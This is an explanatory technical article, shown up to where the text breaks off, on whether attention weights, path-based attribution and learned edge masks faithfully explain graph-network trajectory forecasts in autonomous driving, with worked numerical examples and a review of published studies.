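# Explaining graph neural network motion predictions through edge importance in autonomous driving

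## What does a graph-based motion predictor compute?

Motion prediction is the task of forecasting the positions of road users over the next few seconds from their past motion and a map of the road. Autonomous vehicles need these forecasts to plan a safe path, which has to avoid where other road users will be as well as where they are now. *Long-term Traffic Scene Prediction via Polynomial Representations in Autonomous Driving* (Yao, 2026) describes the usual arrangement, in which a perception module detects and tracks road users, a prediction module forecasts their movement, and a planning module uses the forecasts as constraints on the vehicle's path. Some newer systems train a single network from sensor data to planned path, but the competitive ones typically keep motion prediction as an explicit intermediate step.

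Early predictors extended a vehicle's current motion with simple physics, or first guessed its manoeuvre from a hand-written list. Their reasoning was easy to follow, but they captured little of how road users affect one another. Neural networks trained on large collections of recorded traffic now do better, but their forecasts are much harder to explain. Many of these networks treat the scene as a graph, so one possible explanation is to score the connections and present the highest-scoring ones as the reason for the forecast. Whether the scores can explain the forecast depends first on what the network does with the connections.

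### A junction as a graph

In an example scene, a car is about to turn right at a junction. A pedestrian is walking over the crossing at the entrance to the side road. Two cars are parked along the kerb, and the map contains lane segments that lead straight on and round the corner. The turning car is the focal agent, the road user whose future trajectory the model must predict. The autonomous vehicle making the prediction is another car nearby.

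A scene graph represents all this as nodes (agents and lane segments) and edges (interactions). The recipe here comes from XHGP, the Explainable Heterogeneous Graph-based Policy, a model that Carrasco Limeros, Majchrowska and colleagues (2023), in *Towards explainable motion prediction using heterogeneous graph representations*, designed with explanation in mind. "Heterogeneous" means that nodes and edges come in types. A vehicle or pedestrian node holds two seconds of positions, speeds, accelerations and turning rates. A lane node is a 20-metre piece of centreline, and each point on it has a position, a direction and flags for stop lines, crosswalks and traffic lights. The graph covers an area reaching 80 m ahead of the focal agent, 20 m behind it and 50 m laterally, and contains up to about 100 nodes. Five rules supply the edges:

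| Edge type | When the model draws it | In the junction scene |
|---|---|---|
| Successor | One lane segment continues into the next | Approach lane to turning lane |
| Proximal | Two lane segments lie close together and point in similar directions | Approach lane and the lane beside it |
| Vehicle-to-lane | The lane is within 10 m of the vehicle; the focal agent gets an edge to every lane in the area | Turning car to all lane segments |
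| Vehicle-to-vehicle | The two are less than 20 m apart | Parked car to turning car |
| Pedestrian-to-vehicle | The two are less than 20 m apart | Pedestrian to turning car |

The edge types carry information. Da and Zhang (2022), in *Path-Aware Graph Attention for HD Maps in Motion Prediction*, point out that a sequential link between two lanes permits driving from one into the other, while a lateral link permits only a lane change. A system that confused the two could cut across lanes illegally. The distance limits, which the designers choose, also matter. In XHGP, a car 25 m from the focal agent has no direct edge to it, so scoring the edges cannot identify a direct interaction between them.

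### One round of message passing

XHGP first turns the data at each node into a vector, a list of 32 numbers. The graph then comes into play through message passing, in which each node updates its vector with information from its neighbours. Joshi (2025), in *Transformers are Graph Neural Networks*, breaks a round into three steps, and they fit into one line:

$$h_i' = \phi\Big(h_i,\ \bigoplus_{j} \psi(h_i, h_j)\Big)$$

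Here $h_i$ is the vector of the receiving node and $h_j$ is the vector of a neighbour. For the turning car, the round works as follows.

1. *Message.* A learned function ψ produces one message for each incoming edge: one from the pedestrian and one from each parked car.
2. *Aggregation.* The operation ⊕ merges the messages into one. It can be a sum, a mean or a maximum, as long as the order of the neighbours makes no difference.
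3. *Update.* A second learned function φ combines the merged message with the car's old vector to give its new one, $h_i'$.

Suppose each message is a single number: 4 from the pedestrian and 1 from each of the two parked cars. A plain mean gives 2. A network with attention computes a share for each neighbour, and if the shares are 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, the merged message is 3.4. These shares, called attention weights, are what displays of "important interactions" most often show. XHGP computes shares at two levels, once among neighbours of the same type and once among the types.

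XHGP updates all nodes at the same time, in two rounds. After the first round, a parked car's vector contains information about the pedestrian if the two are within 20 m of each other. In the second round, that information passes to the turning car. Information about the pedestrian therefore reaches the turning car both through a direct edge and through the parked cars, so a low score on the direct edge does not show that the pedestrian had no effect.

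To forecast the car's motion, XHGP combines the car's final vector with those of the lane nodes and learns a policy for moving through the lane graph, segment by segment. Each route sampled from this policy then conditions a predicted trajectory. None of the five listed edge types runs from a lane to a vehicle. This suggests that the road layout affects the forecast mainly at this later stage, and that the weights on edges into the turning car concern only other road users.

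### Several futures and one score

The same past can lead to different futures. *Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Driving* (Abdel Madjid, Ahmad and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a vehicle in a lane marked both for going straight and for turning left. Predictors therefore output several alternative trajectories, called modes, usually with a probability for each. XHGP produces ten modes, each with twelve positions over six seconds. In the junction scene, the vehicle might turn right in some modes and go straight on in others, so a request for an explanation has to specify the mode.

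The commonest measure of accuracy is minADE, the minimum average displacement error. For one focal agent and K modes it is

$$\text{minADE}_K = \min_{k \le K}\ \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \lVert \hat{y}_{k,t} - y_t \rVert$$

where $\hat{y}_{k,t}$ is the position that mode k gives for time step t and $y_t$ is the recorded position. One averages the distance along each mode, keeps the smallest average, and then takes the mean over all the focal agents in the test. If one mode turns right and stays within 0.9 m of the true path on average, while the other nine go straight and end up far away, the score is 0.9 m. It would still be 0.9 m if the model had given the right turn a probability of 2%. Probabilities enter only when a model outputs more than K modes, in which case, as Yao explains, the K most probable ones count.

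Miss rate is the share of cases in which no mode comes close enough to the recorded trajectory. Benchmarks define "close enough" differently. In nuScenes, a mode misses if it strays more than 2 m from the true path at any point. Argoverse 2 also uses 2 m, while Waymo sets different limits along and across the direction of travel, and both grow with speed.

Most of the evidence on edge importance and agent removal comes from two datasets. nuScenes has 1,000 scenes from Boston and Singapore, each 20 seconds long, with detailed maps. The Waymo Open Motion Dataset has around 576,000 shorter scenes from six cities, each with 1.1 seconds of history and 8 seconds to predict. XHGP reaches a minADE of 0.94 m and a miss rate of 34% on nuScenes with ten modes. *Mode-as-Sequence* (Zhou, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reports 0.53 m and 12% on Waymo's test set for a single model with six modes. The gap is weak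 evidence of which model is better, since the scenes, time spans and miss thresholds all differ.

### Explicit graphs and attention over everything

XHGP dates from 2023, and most leading predictors now work differently. They represent each agent and each map line as a vector called a token, and use attention to let every token draw information from the others, without a hand-made list of edges. Yao calls attention-based architectures a dominant choice in recent work, and Zhou and colleagues describe the best recent methods as mostly transformers, which are networks built mainly from attention layers. Zhou and colleagues' own model, which took first place in Waymo's 2025 interaction prediction challenge, has an encoder that alternates between attention over an agent's past, attention from agents to the map, and attention among agents. *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning* (2025),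 a study by Waymo's researchers of how forecasting improves with model size and data, also uses transformers.

Transformers and graph attention networks are closely related. Joshi shows that a transformer layer is message passing on a graph in which every token has an edge to every other, and that a graph attention network is a transformer in which each node attends only to its neighbours. *Recall to Predict* (Vivekanandan, Abouelazm and Zöllner, 2026) describes its model's joint attention over agents, lanes and traffic lights as message passing. *Trends in Motion Prediction Toward Deployable and Generalizable Autonomy* (Wang, Lavoie and colleagues, 2025) traces the now dominant practice of encoding roads as lines, not images, to early graph models such as VectorNet and LaneGCN.

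Some recent models still use explicit graphs. *SparScene* (2025) connects lanes as the map does and links agents only to nearby lanes. *Studying the Effect of Explicit Interaction Representations on Learning Scene-level Distributions* (2025) compares seven versions of one predictor to test how the interaction graph's structure affects performance. *HERMES* (2026) keeps separate edges for pairs of vehicles, pairs of pedestrians and mixed pairs, but it predicts the risk of a conflict rather than trajectories. Other models fall between the two designs. *HPNet* (2024) describes its model as based on graph neural networks, but the model uses attention, which it limits to lanes within a set radius. *SILM* (2025) removes the edges to distant agents and then applies attention to the rest.

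Motion predictors now usually use attention over all tokens, often with a mask that blocks some pairs, rather than a typed graph like XHGP's. The main difference for explanation is the number of candidate edges. A fully connected graph of 100 nodes has 9,900 directed edges between distinct nodes, and each edge gets a separate weight in every layer and every attention head (one of several attention operations that run in parallel). Results about edge weights in XHGP are relevant to transformers because the arithmetic is nearly the same, but they may not carry over unchanged.

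### Three meanings of "why"

Suppose the model predicts that the car will slow down, stop before the crossing and then turn, and somebody asks why.

The question may be which parts of the input the model's output depends on. We can find out by changing the input. If deleting the pedestrian changes the output from "stop, then turn" to "turn at once", the output depends on the pedestrian, regardless of what the car did afterwards.

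The question may instead be which inputs make the forecast more accurate, meaning closer to the recorded future. The answer can be different, because an input can influence the forecast and make it less accurate. For example, if the driver in the recording saw a gap and turned without stopping, deleting the pedestrian changes the forecast and improves it.

The question may instead be what made the driver slow down. In *Social Interactions for Autonomous Driving*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2022) adopt a definition on which road users interact when their behaviour can be read as a response to the possibility that they will soon occupy the same space at the same time. This definition covers the turning driver and the pedestrian but not the parked cars, although these are physical obstacles that may well affect how the driver steers. Wang and colleagues also argue that drivers often do not interact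 with anyone. When drivers keep their lane on a highway or make a protected turn at traffic lights, they respond mainly to the road and the signals.

A model can forecast well using inputs that didn't matter to the driver. Carrasco Limeros and colleagues found that XHGP's importance scores were high for some vehicles and pedestrians that took little part in the scene and merely marked the edge of the road. They suspect that this happens because the graph describes lanes only by their centrelines. If so, the model would be using a row of parked cars, for example, to locate the kerb, which the graph omits. This guess is sensible, but it assumes that the scores reflect what the model uses.

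Different people need to know different things about a forecast. A developer who wants to correct a bad one has to know what it depended on. Carrasco Limeros and colleagues also mention type approval and auditing, and note that regulators increasingly demand traceability, data logging and explainability from AI systems. After a collision, an investigator would probably ask whether the pedestrian affected the vehicle's forecast at all and, separately, what the other driver was reacting to.

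### Faithfulness, plausibility and two tests

Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects what the model's output depends on. Carrasco Limeros and colleagues describe it as finding inputs "important to the model, not (only) to the human". Plausibility is how convincing an explanation looks to a person, whether or not it is faithful.

An explanation can look plausible even if it misrepresents what the model used. A thick line from the pedestrian to the turning car, marking that edge as important, is plausible because any driver would slow down for someone on the crossing. But the model may have made no use of the pedestrian and predicted the stop from the crosswalk flag on the lane segment. The picture would then hide a danger, since where there is no crossing the model would presumably make much the same forecast whether or not a pedestrian stepped out. A thick line to a parked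 car looks like a mistake, but it may be faithful, and a developer would learn more from it.

Researchers test explanations by changing the graph, because looking at a picture of it cannot show whether an explanation is correct. An explanation is necessary if removing the selected edges changes the output, and sufficient if keeping only those edges preserves it. An explanation can meet one condition without the other. If the pedestrian and the crosswalk flag are each enough to produce the predicted stop, removing the pedestrian alone doesn't change the prediction, so the pedestrian's edge fails the necessity test even though the model uses it. The edge can also be necessary but not sufficient, because a graph without lanes may not contain enough information to predict the turn.

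Both tests need a rule for when two trajectories count as the same, because almost any deletion will move the predicted positions by a few centimetres. XHGP uses a limit of 2 m, and its Fidelity scores give the share of cases in which the forecast moves at least that far. A forecast can therefore count as unchanged even if it moves by well over a metre, which is a large shift at a pedestrian crossing.

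## What does an attention weight on an edge measure?

An attention weight is a neighbour's share of the merged message. It is the easiest measure of edge importance to obtain, because the model already computes it when making a forecast, and a developer only has to save and draw it. The weight is one factor in a longer calculation, so a weight of 0.6 on the edge from a parked car does not mean that the car accounts for 60% of the forecast.

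### From scores to shares

A graph attention layer first computes a score for each neighbour j of a receiving node i. It then turns the scores into shares with a softmax, a function whose outputs are positive and add up to 1. Finally, it adds up the messages in proportion to their shares. In XHGP, the calculation is

$$s_{ij} = a^{\top}\,\mathrm{LeakyReLU}\big([W z_i \,\Vert\, W z_j]\big), \qquad \alpha_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_k e^{s_{ik}}}, \qquad m_i = \sum_j \alpha_{ij}\, W z_j$$

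Here $z_i$ and $z_j$ are the vectors of the two nodes, W is a learned matrix, and the double bar joins two vectors end to end. LeakyReLU keeps positive numbers and shrinks negative ones, and a is a learned vector that reduces the result to a single number. Scores of 2, 0 and 0 give shares of 0.79, 0.11 and 0.11. Scores of 7, 5 and 5 give the same shares, because softmax depends only on the differences between scores.

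As Carrasco Limeros and colleagues print it, this formula has no term specific to the pair of road users that an edge connects. LeakyReLU acts on each number separately, so the score splits into one part that depends only on the receiver and another that depends only on the neighbour. The receiver's part is the same for every neighbour, so the softmax cancels it. If one parked car gets twice the weight of another at one receiving vehicle in the first round, it therefore gets twice the weight at every vehicle that has both as neighbours, including one that is driving away from them. The weights can still reflect how far each neighbour is from the focal agent if the model measures positions from there, and the released software may compute the scores differently.

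An earlier graph model, *SCOUT* (Carrasco, Fernández Llorca and Sotelo, 2021), adds a feature of the edge itself to the attention score, so a neighbour can rank high for one receiver and low for another.

Of XHGP's two levels of attention, the object level applies the formula above separately to each type of neighbour, so that vehicles compete only with vehicles and pedestrians only with pedestrians. The result is one merged message per type. At the type level, a second softmax divides the total among these merged messages and the node's own vector:

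$$h_i' = \mathrm{ELU}\Big(b_i^{\text{self}}\, h_i + \sum_{T} b_i^{T} \sum_{j \in T} \alpha_{ij}\, W z_j\Big)$$

The b values are the type-level shares. ELU leaves positive numbers unchanged and compresses negative ones so that they never fall below −1. A neighbour's full share is the product of its type-level and object-level weights. Suppose the turning car from the junction scene gives 0.5 to its own vector, 0.3 to vehicles and 0.2 to pedestrians, and the two parked cars have object-level weights of 0.7 and 0.3. Their full shares are 0.21 and 0.09. The pedestrian is the only one in the scene, so it has an object-level weight of 1 and a full share of 0.2.

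That object-level weight is 1 because the node has only one neighbour of that type, and it would be 1 whether the pedestrian was stepping into the road or walking away from it. More generally, the average weight among n neighbours is 1/n, so a weight of 0.3 is high among twenty neighbours and low among two. Carrasco Limeros and colleagues combine the two levels before drawing the edges, which helps because the type-level weight can shrink if pedestrians as a group matter little.

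### A large weight on a small message

The weight also doesn't measure what the message contains. For simplicity, suppose that a single softmax covers all three neighbours of the turning car, each message is one number, and negative numbers shift the forecast towards braking.

| Neighbour | Weight | Message | Weight × message | Shift in the sum after deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First parked car | 0.6 | +0.1 | +0.06 | −0.615 |
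| Second parked car | 0.3 | +0.1 | +0.03 | −0.176 |
| Pedestrian | 0.1 | −4.0 | −0.40 | +0.41 |

The sum is −0.31. The first parked car has the largest attention weight and the pedestrian has the smallest, but the pedestrian's direct contribution is by far the largest in magnitude and is the only reason the sum is negative.

Deletion gives a third ranking. When a neighbour disappears, the softmax rescales the remaining weights so that they again add up to 1. Without the first parked car, the second car's weight rises from 0.3 to 0.75 and the pedestrian's from 0.1 to 0.25, so the sum falls to −0.925. Without the pedestrian, the sum becomes +0.1. For any neighbour j the shift is

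$$\Delta_j = \frac{\alpha_{ij}}{1-\alpha_{ij}}\,(m_i - v_j)$$

where $v_j$ is the neighbour's message and $m_i$ the original sum. Deletion therefore has a large effect when the neighbour has a high weight and its message differs from the weighted average. A neighbour whose message equals that average can have a weight of 0.9 and make no difference.

The first parked car ranks highest by deletion, even though its message is close to zero, because it takes up attention weight that would otherwise go to the pedestrian. Whether the car counts as important depends on whether the reader wants to know what the forecast would be without it, which calls for the deletion figure, or which message produced the braking, which calls for the contribution.

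The next step in the network can change the order again. If the sum passes through ELU, −0.31 becomes −0.27 and −0.925 becomes −0.60, while +0.1 stays the same. Deleting the first parked car now shifts the result by −0.34 and deleting the pedestrian shifts it by +0.37, so the pedestrian has the larger effect, even though all three weights are unchanged. A real predictor applies many more such functions between an attention layer and the forecast, and any of them can amplify or suppress a difference in the sum.

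### Routes that avoid the neighbours

A forecast may also depend very little on the weighted sum. XHGP joins the focal agent's final vector to its vector from before any message passing. The later stages can then predict from the car's own past motion and the lanes without using the neighbours, even though the object-level weights among those neighbours still add up to 1.

SCOUT has a similar bypass, which adds each graph layer's input back to its output, and it transforms the receiving node's own features with a separate matrix. Carrasco and colleagues report that removing this matrix raised the prediction error by at least 11%, and that removing the bypass also made the forecasts noticeably worse. This is unsurprising, because where a car will be in a few seconds depends heavily on its own speed and heading. A picture of the weights on neighbours therefore leaves out an input that the forecasts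 clearly depend on.

Ordinary softmax weights are always positive and sum to 1, so the neighbours share a total weight of 1 even when none of them matters. If a node's only neighbours are two irrelevant parked cars with equal scores, each gets 0.5. XHGP's type-level softmax can give the neighbours little weight in total, because the node's own vector is also an option and can receive most of the weight.

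### Following the weights through the layers

With two rounds of message passing, every edge has two attention weights, which a display has to combine, usually by averaging them. In *Faithful and Accurate Self-Attention Attribution for Message Passing Neural Networks*, Shin, Li and colleagues (2024) argue that the average ignores how information reaches the node of interest, and propose a calculation called GATT instead.

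GATT uses the computation tree of the target node. The target is at the root. One level below are its neighbours and the target itself, since in these networks every node also passes a message to itself. Below each of them are their own neighbours, and so on for as many levels as the network has layers. An edge can appear in the tree several times. For each appearance, GATT takes the edge's weight and multiplies it by every weight on the path from there up to the root, and then adds the results. With $A^{(l)}$ as the table of all weights in layer l, the score of the edge from j to i for target v is

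$$\phi^{v}_{j \to i} = \sum_{l=1}^{L} \big[A^{(L)} \cdots A^{(l+1)}\big]_{v i}\; \big[A^{(l)}\big]_{i j}$$

In the last layer, the bracketed product has no factors, so it is 1 if i is the target and 0 otherwise.

In an example from Shin and colleagues, an edge into the target has a weight of 0.9 in the first layer and 0.25 in the second. The target gives its own first-layer vector a weight of 0.25 in the second layer, so the edge's score is 0.25 + 0.9 × 0.25 = 0.475. The plain average of the edge's two weights would be 0.575, but it doesn't account for the second layer reducing the first-layer contribution to a quarter.

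The calculation helps to show indirect routes in a traffic scene. Suppose a parked car gives the pedestrian a weight of 0.5 in the first round, and the turning car gives the parked car a weight of 0.6 in the second. The edge from the pedestrian to the parked car then scores 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.30. If the turning car gives the pedestrian a weight of only 0.1 in the second round, a drawing of that round's weights would not show the main route by which information about the pedestrian reaches the turning car.

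Shin and colleagues tested GATT's scores on seven real-world networks, most of them citation networks, in which the model classifies nodes. For 100 random nodes in each network, they weakened every edge that could affect the node, one at a time, and recorded how far the model's confidence in its original answer fell. For the standard graph attention network, GAT, the correlation between GATT's scores and the fall in confidence was between 0.69 and 0.88, compared with 0.05 to 0.37 for averaged weights. Leaving out either part of the method lowered the correlation on the citation network Cora. With a three-layer model, it was 0.86 for full GATT, 0.64 without the multiplication along the path, 0.69 when the method averaged over an edge's appearances instead of adding them, and 0.10 for averaged weights.

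Other tests used artificial graphs where the correct explanation is known. In one, some nodes carry an infection, and the correct explanation is the path from an infected node to the target. GATT scored 0.998 at separating the edges on that path from the others, and averaged attention weights scored 0.879, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

The results are much worse for GATv2, a revised network in which the receiver's state can change how it ranks its neighbours. For this network, the correlations between GATT's scores and the fall in confidence are only 0.03 to 0.27. GATT still predicted fairly well which edges would change the model's answer outright, but it predicted the size of smaller effects poorly.

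The test may be part of the problem. Shin and colleagues set an edge's score to zero before the softmax instead of deleting the edge, because deletion creates graphs unlike those in training. Softmax depends only on the differences between scores, so zeroing a score can strengthen the edge, as it does when all the scores are negative. This should be less of a problem in GAT, whose formula shrinks negative scores. XHGP's printed formula applies LeakyReLU at the same point as GATv2 but ranks neighbours in the same order for every receiver, as GAT does, so neither model's results are a safe guide to XHGP.

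GATT solves only the problem of combining attention weights across layers. In a one-layer network it returns the plain weights, which in the three-neighbour example are 0.6, 0.3 and, for the pedestrian, 0.1. The calculation doesn't use the content of the messages. Applying GATT to XHGP would also require multiplying in the type-level shares along each path, and the result would still leave out the route by which the focal agent's own vector bypasses the neighbours.

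### The dispute over attention as explanation

Language researchers debated this question several years earlier, and Carrasco Limeros and colleagues refer to that debate when they call attention a proxy for explainability. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, examined models that assign a weight to each word in a text, then classify the text or answer a question about it. They argued that if the weights explain the output, the weights should agree with other measures of a word's importance, and substantially different weights should lead to a different output.

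The first test compared the weights with gradients, which measure how strongly the output responds to a small change in each word, and with the effect of leaving each word out. It used Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and 0 when they are unrelated. For film reviews, the average τ between attention and gradients was 0.37, and between attention and leaving words out it was about 0.3. On the other tasks the figures were mostly below 0.5. Gradients and leaving words out agreed considerably better with each other than either did with attention.

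In the second test, they shuffled the weights among the words 100 times per text and found that the output often barely changed, even when the original weights were concentrated on a few words. They then searched for weights that differed as much as possible from the original ones but kept the output almost the same, and usually found some. In one negative film review, the model had put a high weight on "waste". An alternative set of weights emphasised "was" and gave the same verdict, so someone who saw only those weights would explain the verdict quite differently.

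Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, find the first set of results convincing but dispute the second. A trained model computes its attention weights with parameters learned together with the rest of the model. Jain and Wallace replaced the weights by hand, separately for each text, so they did not show that any model would produce the alternatives. Wiegreffe and Pinter also object that a second explanation does not refute the first, because people use attention as an explanation without claiming that it is the only one.

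To support this, they first trained models with equal weights on all words. On some tasks, these did almost as well as models with learned attention. On news articles, for example, F1 (an accuracy measure where 1 is perfect) was 0.960 with equal weights and 0.964 with attention. Such tasks cannot settle the question, because the model hardly needs attention for them. They next retrained the same model from different random starting points to see how much the weights vary by chance. On one medical task, the weights varied a great deal for one of the two classes, which makes the alternative weights less remarkable.

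Wiegreffe and Pinter then trained complete models to imitate the original outputs while using different weights. The models succeeded, but their weights could not differ from the originals as much as Jain and Wallace's had without making the imitation less accurate. They also gave each set of weights to a simpler model that looks at each word in isolation. On film reviews, it scored 0.905 with the original weights, 0.863 with equal weights and 0.700 with the imitator's weights. The original weights evidently held information about which words matter that the other weights lacked. On one of the four tasks, however, the imitator's weights did just as well as the originals.

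The two papers agree more than their titles suggest. Wiegreffe and Pinter show that trained weights contain useful information about the task, but not that the weights reveal what a particular output depended on. They also say that the existence of alternatives should worry anyone who wants one faithful account of the model. Jain and Wallace concede that gradients and leaving words out are not a gold standard, and that a single output may have several good explanations.

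Jain and Wallace suspect the main problem is that their network reads the words in sequence, so by the time it computes attention, each word's vector contains information from the whole text. When they used a simpler network that keeps the words separate, agreement between attention and gradients on film reviews rose from 0.37 to about 0.65. The same distinction applies to the traffic graph in XHGP. In the first round, as in the simpler network, the vectors are still separate, and each describes one road user or one piece of lane. By the second round they include information from neighbours, so a weight on a parked car is partly a weight on what that car received from its neighbours. First-round weights are therefore easier to assign to a road user, but they are further from the output.

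The finding that very different weights can give the same output probably carries over less well. An average film review in these experiments has 179 words, and the model combines them into a single verdict, so many different sets of weights can produce the same verdict. A car in XHGP has far fewer neighbours and merges their messages into a vector of 32 numbers. If there are ten neighbours and no message is a combination of the others, only one set of weights gives that vector. When messages resemble each other, however, weight can shift between them with little effect. In the three-neighbour example, the two parked cars send the same message, so swapping their weights leaves the sum at −0.31, while swapping those of the first car and the pedestrian changes it to −2.36. A model's output can therefore be quite sensitive to the weights overall, even though there is no good reason to prefer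 one car in a parked row to the next. Transformers that attend to hundreds of agents and lane pieces at once are more like the film review model.

Wiegreffe and Pinter's controls would also work for driving. One can train a predictor with equal weights and see whether accuracy suffers, or train it several times and see whether the same pedestrian gets a high weight each time. Carrasco and colleagues came close to the first test when they compared learned attention in SCOUT with fixed weights that fall with distance. Learned attention gave the lowest error, though they attribute this partly to the model having several attention heads. The comparison suggests that the learned weights help the model predict, but it cannot show that the weight on any one edge is right.

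Attention weights remain a weak guide to behaviour in recent work on language models. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) examines instructions not to use a certain word. When the pull towards the word was strong, the share of attention on the forbidden word was 0.011 when the model failed and 0.012 when it complied, and the share on "Do not" was 0.006 in both cases. The paper describes attention weights as a routing signal, "not a direct indicator of information use".

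### The evidence from driving models

Much of the early case for attention in driving consists of pictures. Carrasco and colleagues displayed SCOUT's weights alongside results from Integrated Gradients, a method that adds up the model's sensitivity to an input as it moves from a neutral value to its actual one. According to Carrasco Limeros and colleagues, the illustrations covered four carefully selected scenarios and showed that the positions of the nearest road users were important. Selected scenes can show that the weights sometimes look sensible, but not how often they do. SCOUT's scores also depend on a feature of the edge. If that is the distance-based feature its designers describe, we would expect the design itself to produce some emphasis on near neighbours. Carrasco Limeros and colleagues also cite Zhang and Li (2022), who proposed using learned attention to explain transformer-based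 predictors.

Hazard, Bhagat and colleagues (2022), in *Importance is in your attention*, went further and checked the scores by removing agents. They wanted to help a planner with limited computing time concentrate on the road users that could affect the autonomous vehicle's path. The prediction model already produces the scores, so using them would avoid the need for people to label those road users. The researchers trained LaneGCN, an established graph-based predictor, on the nuPlan dataset and ran it on 2,000 random scenes, with the autonomous vehicle as the focal agent.

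Hazard and colleagues use "attention" to mean something different from the weights discussed so far. LaneGCN has no softmax in this part of the network and just adds up the messages. They score each agent by the length of its whole message vector, so the score depends on the message's content. For transformers, they propose the equivalent, the length of the weighted message. In the three-neighbour example, this would give 0.06, 0.03 and 0.40, with the pedestrian first. Because LaneGCN doesn't rescale anything, deleting an agent changes the sum by exactly that agent's message, so the score should do well in a removal test.

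The attention score predicted an agent's effect on the forecast moderately well. When the researchers removed the highest-scoring agent in each scene, the correlation between its score and the distance the predicted path moved was 0.477. For the second and third agents it was 0.341 and 0.211. Squaring these correlations shows that a straight-line relationship with the score accounts for 23%, 12% and 4% of the variation. The results for prediction error are harder to interpret because the published table seems to have two columns swapped. It lists 0.228 as the correlation between the top agent's score and the change in error, but 0.228 is the square of 0.477. If the columns are swapped, the correct correlation is 0.128, and the score would be a partial guide to how far an agent moves the forecast but a very poor guide to whether the agent makes it more accurate.

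The correlations reported by Hazard and colleagues compare agents of the same rank across different scenes. They show that a top-ranked agent with a high score tends to matter more than a top-ranked agent with a low score in another scene. This is narrower than the paper's conclusion that the model rightly gives more attention to the most important agents, because it does not directly show that the first agent in a scene matters more than the second, which is what a planner needs to know. Most removals also had very little effect on the predicted path. The median change in direction was 0.002 radians, about a tenth of a degree, but a few paths moved by as much as 20 m, so a small number of scenes can strongly influence the correlation.

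The study also shows that an agent's attention score can depend heavily on the layer used. LaneGCN has two attention layers between agents, and in the median scene at least one agent's normalised score changed by 0.37 from one to the other. But the correlation between the scores and the effect of removal was almost the same whether Hazard and colleagues used the last layer, the average or the maximum (0.50 to 0.52). Displays that use the layers differently could look quite different for a particular scene and still be about equally good on average.

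Attention can be more informative when some weights are exactly zero. *Exploring Social Posterior Collapse in Variational Autoencoder for Interaction Modeling* (Tang, Zhan and Tomizuka, 2021) investigates whether a predictor ignores other road users altogether. It studies variational autoencoders, which learn to compress a recorded future trajectory into a short code and reconstruct the trajectory from it. Because the model sees this future during training, it can reconstruct it from the agent's own past and future without learning anything about other road users. The training objective even penalises the extra information that other road users would add to the code. If the model ignores them during training, it won't have learned to use them when it later has to predict without seeing the future.

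Softmax would hide this failure behind a set of small positive weights. Tang and colleagues replaced it with a function called 1.5-entmax:

$$\alpha_{ij} = \max\!\big(s_{ij}/2 - \tau,\ 0\big)^2$$

where the threshold τ takes whatever value makes the shares add up to 1. Scores of 2, 0 and 0, which softmax turns into 0.79, 0.11 and 0.11, now become 1, 0 and 0. With this function in place they found that the standard model was indeed prone to ignoring the neighbours' past motion. Changes to the model and its training made it use the neighbours more, and improved its forecasts in settings where the neighbours' past was informative.

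A zero weight is stronger evidence about an edge's effect than a large weight is. If a neighbour's weight is exactly zero, its message does not enter the sum, and deleting the edge leaves the other weights unchanged, so the edge has no direct effect in that layer. The neighbour may still have an effect through another layer or a third road user. A positive weight shows only that the message entered the sum, and the message's effect still depends on its content and on later layers. Sparse attention is therefore useful for detecting a model that ignores its surroundings, but less reliable for judging which neighbour mattered most. In *Designing Explainable Autonomous Driving System for Trustworthy Interaction*, a dissertation that includes this work, Tang (2022) warns that explanations produced by neural networks, including attention, can be "ambiguous and misleading".

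Another remedy is to give the softmax a "null" option that contributes nothing. The Recall to Predict model of Vivekanandan and colleagues does this when it picks candidate trajectories from a bank of 4,096 recorded movements. Six query vectors, one for each mode, gather information from the focal agent's history and from its neighbours. A softmax then divides the weight among the history, the neighbours and a learned null option. The null option receives about 50% of the weight, the neighbours about 42%, and the agent's own history less than 8%.

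The large null share shows how much weight an ordinary softmax might have to spread over inputs that are of little use to the model. The 42% is the combined share of all the neighbours. Weights within that group add up to 1, so a neighbour with 0.9 of a query's attention within the group has about 0.38 overall. The percentages also don't include the effect of another learned gate, which can shrink each source's contribution.

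Vivekanandan and colleagues conclude that the model relies more on the agent's neighbours than on its own past when selecting candidates. In their gate experiments, however, most of the improvement in accuracy came with the agent's own history, which has less than 8% of the weight. On the Argoverse 2 validation data, minADE was 0.729 m with all the gates off and 0.669 m with only the gate for the agent's own history on. Adding the neighbours' gate lowered minADE to 0.665 m and the miss rate from 14.8% to 14.4%. These results do not isolate the neighbours' contribution, because the neighbours also reach the forecast through a separate scene encoder, and no run had only the neighbours' gate on.

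## How does a learned edge mask explain one predicted trajectory?

To learn an edge mask, a program weakens some of the graph's edges, reruns the trained predictor and measures how far one chosen trajectory moves. After many trials, it finds a small set of edges that keeps the trajectory almost where it was. Each trial runs the whole network, so the mask, unlike attention weights, can reflect the content of the messages and the effect of later layers.

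### From a small subgraph to a soft mask

Ying, Bourgeois and colleagues (2019) introduced the best-known method of this kind in *GNNExplainer*, for networks that classify nodes or whole graphs. They wanted to find a small subgraph $G_S$ that carries as much information as possible about the model's prediction Y:

$$\max_{G_S}\ \mathrm{MI}(Y, G_S) = H(Y) - H(Y \mid G_S), \qquad |G_S| \le K$$

H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty, and K limits the size of the subgraph. The trained model doesn't change, so H(Y) is constant. The task is therefore to find the small subgraph that makes the prediction least uncertain.

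Nobody can try every subgraph, since a graph with 200 edges has about 10⁶⁰ of them. Ying and colleagues therefore replace the choice between keeping and dropping an edge with a value between 0 and 1, and adjust all the values together:

1. Give each edge a random mask value near 0.5.
2. Run the model with each edge scaled by its value.
3. Measure how much the output differs from the original prediction.
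4. Add a penalty for the size of the mask and another for values that are neither clearly 0 nor clearly 1.
5. Work out how the total would respond to a small change in each value, move each value a little in the direction that lowers the total, and return to step 2.

The model's weights stay fixed while the program learns the mask. The program then discards the edges with low mask values. Ying and colleagues concede that their mathematical argument for using intermediate values assumes a convexity that neural networks lack. In their experiments, the search still often reached a good local minimum, a solution that no small change can improve.

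### The version for trajectories

A trajectory is a list of positions, so Carrasco Limeros and colleagues replace the classification term with a distance. For XHGP, they minimise

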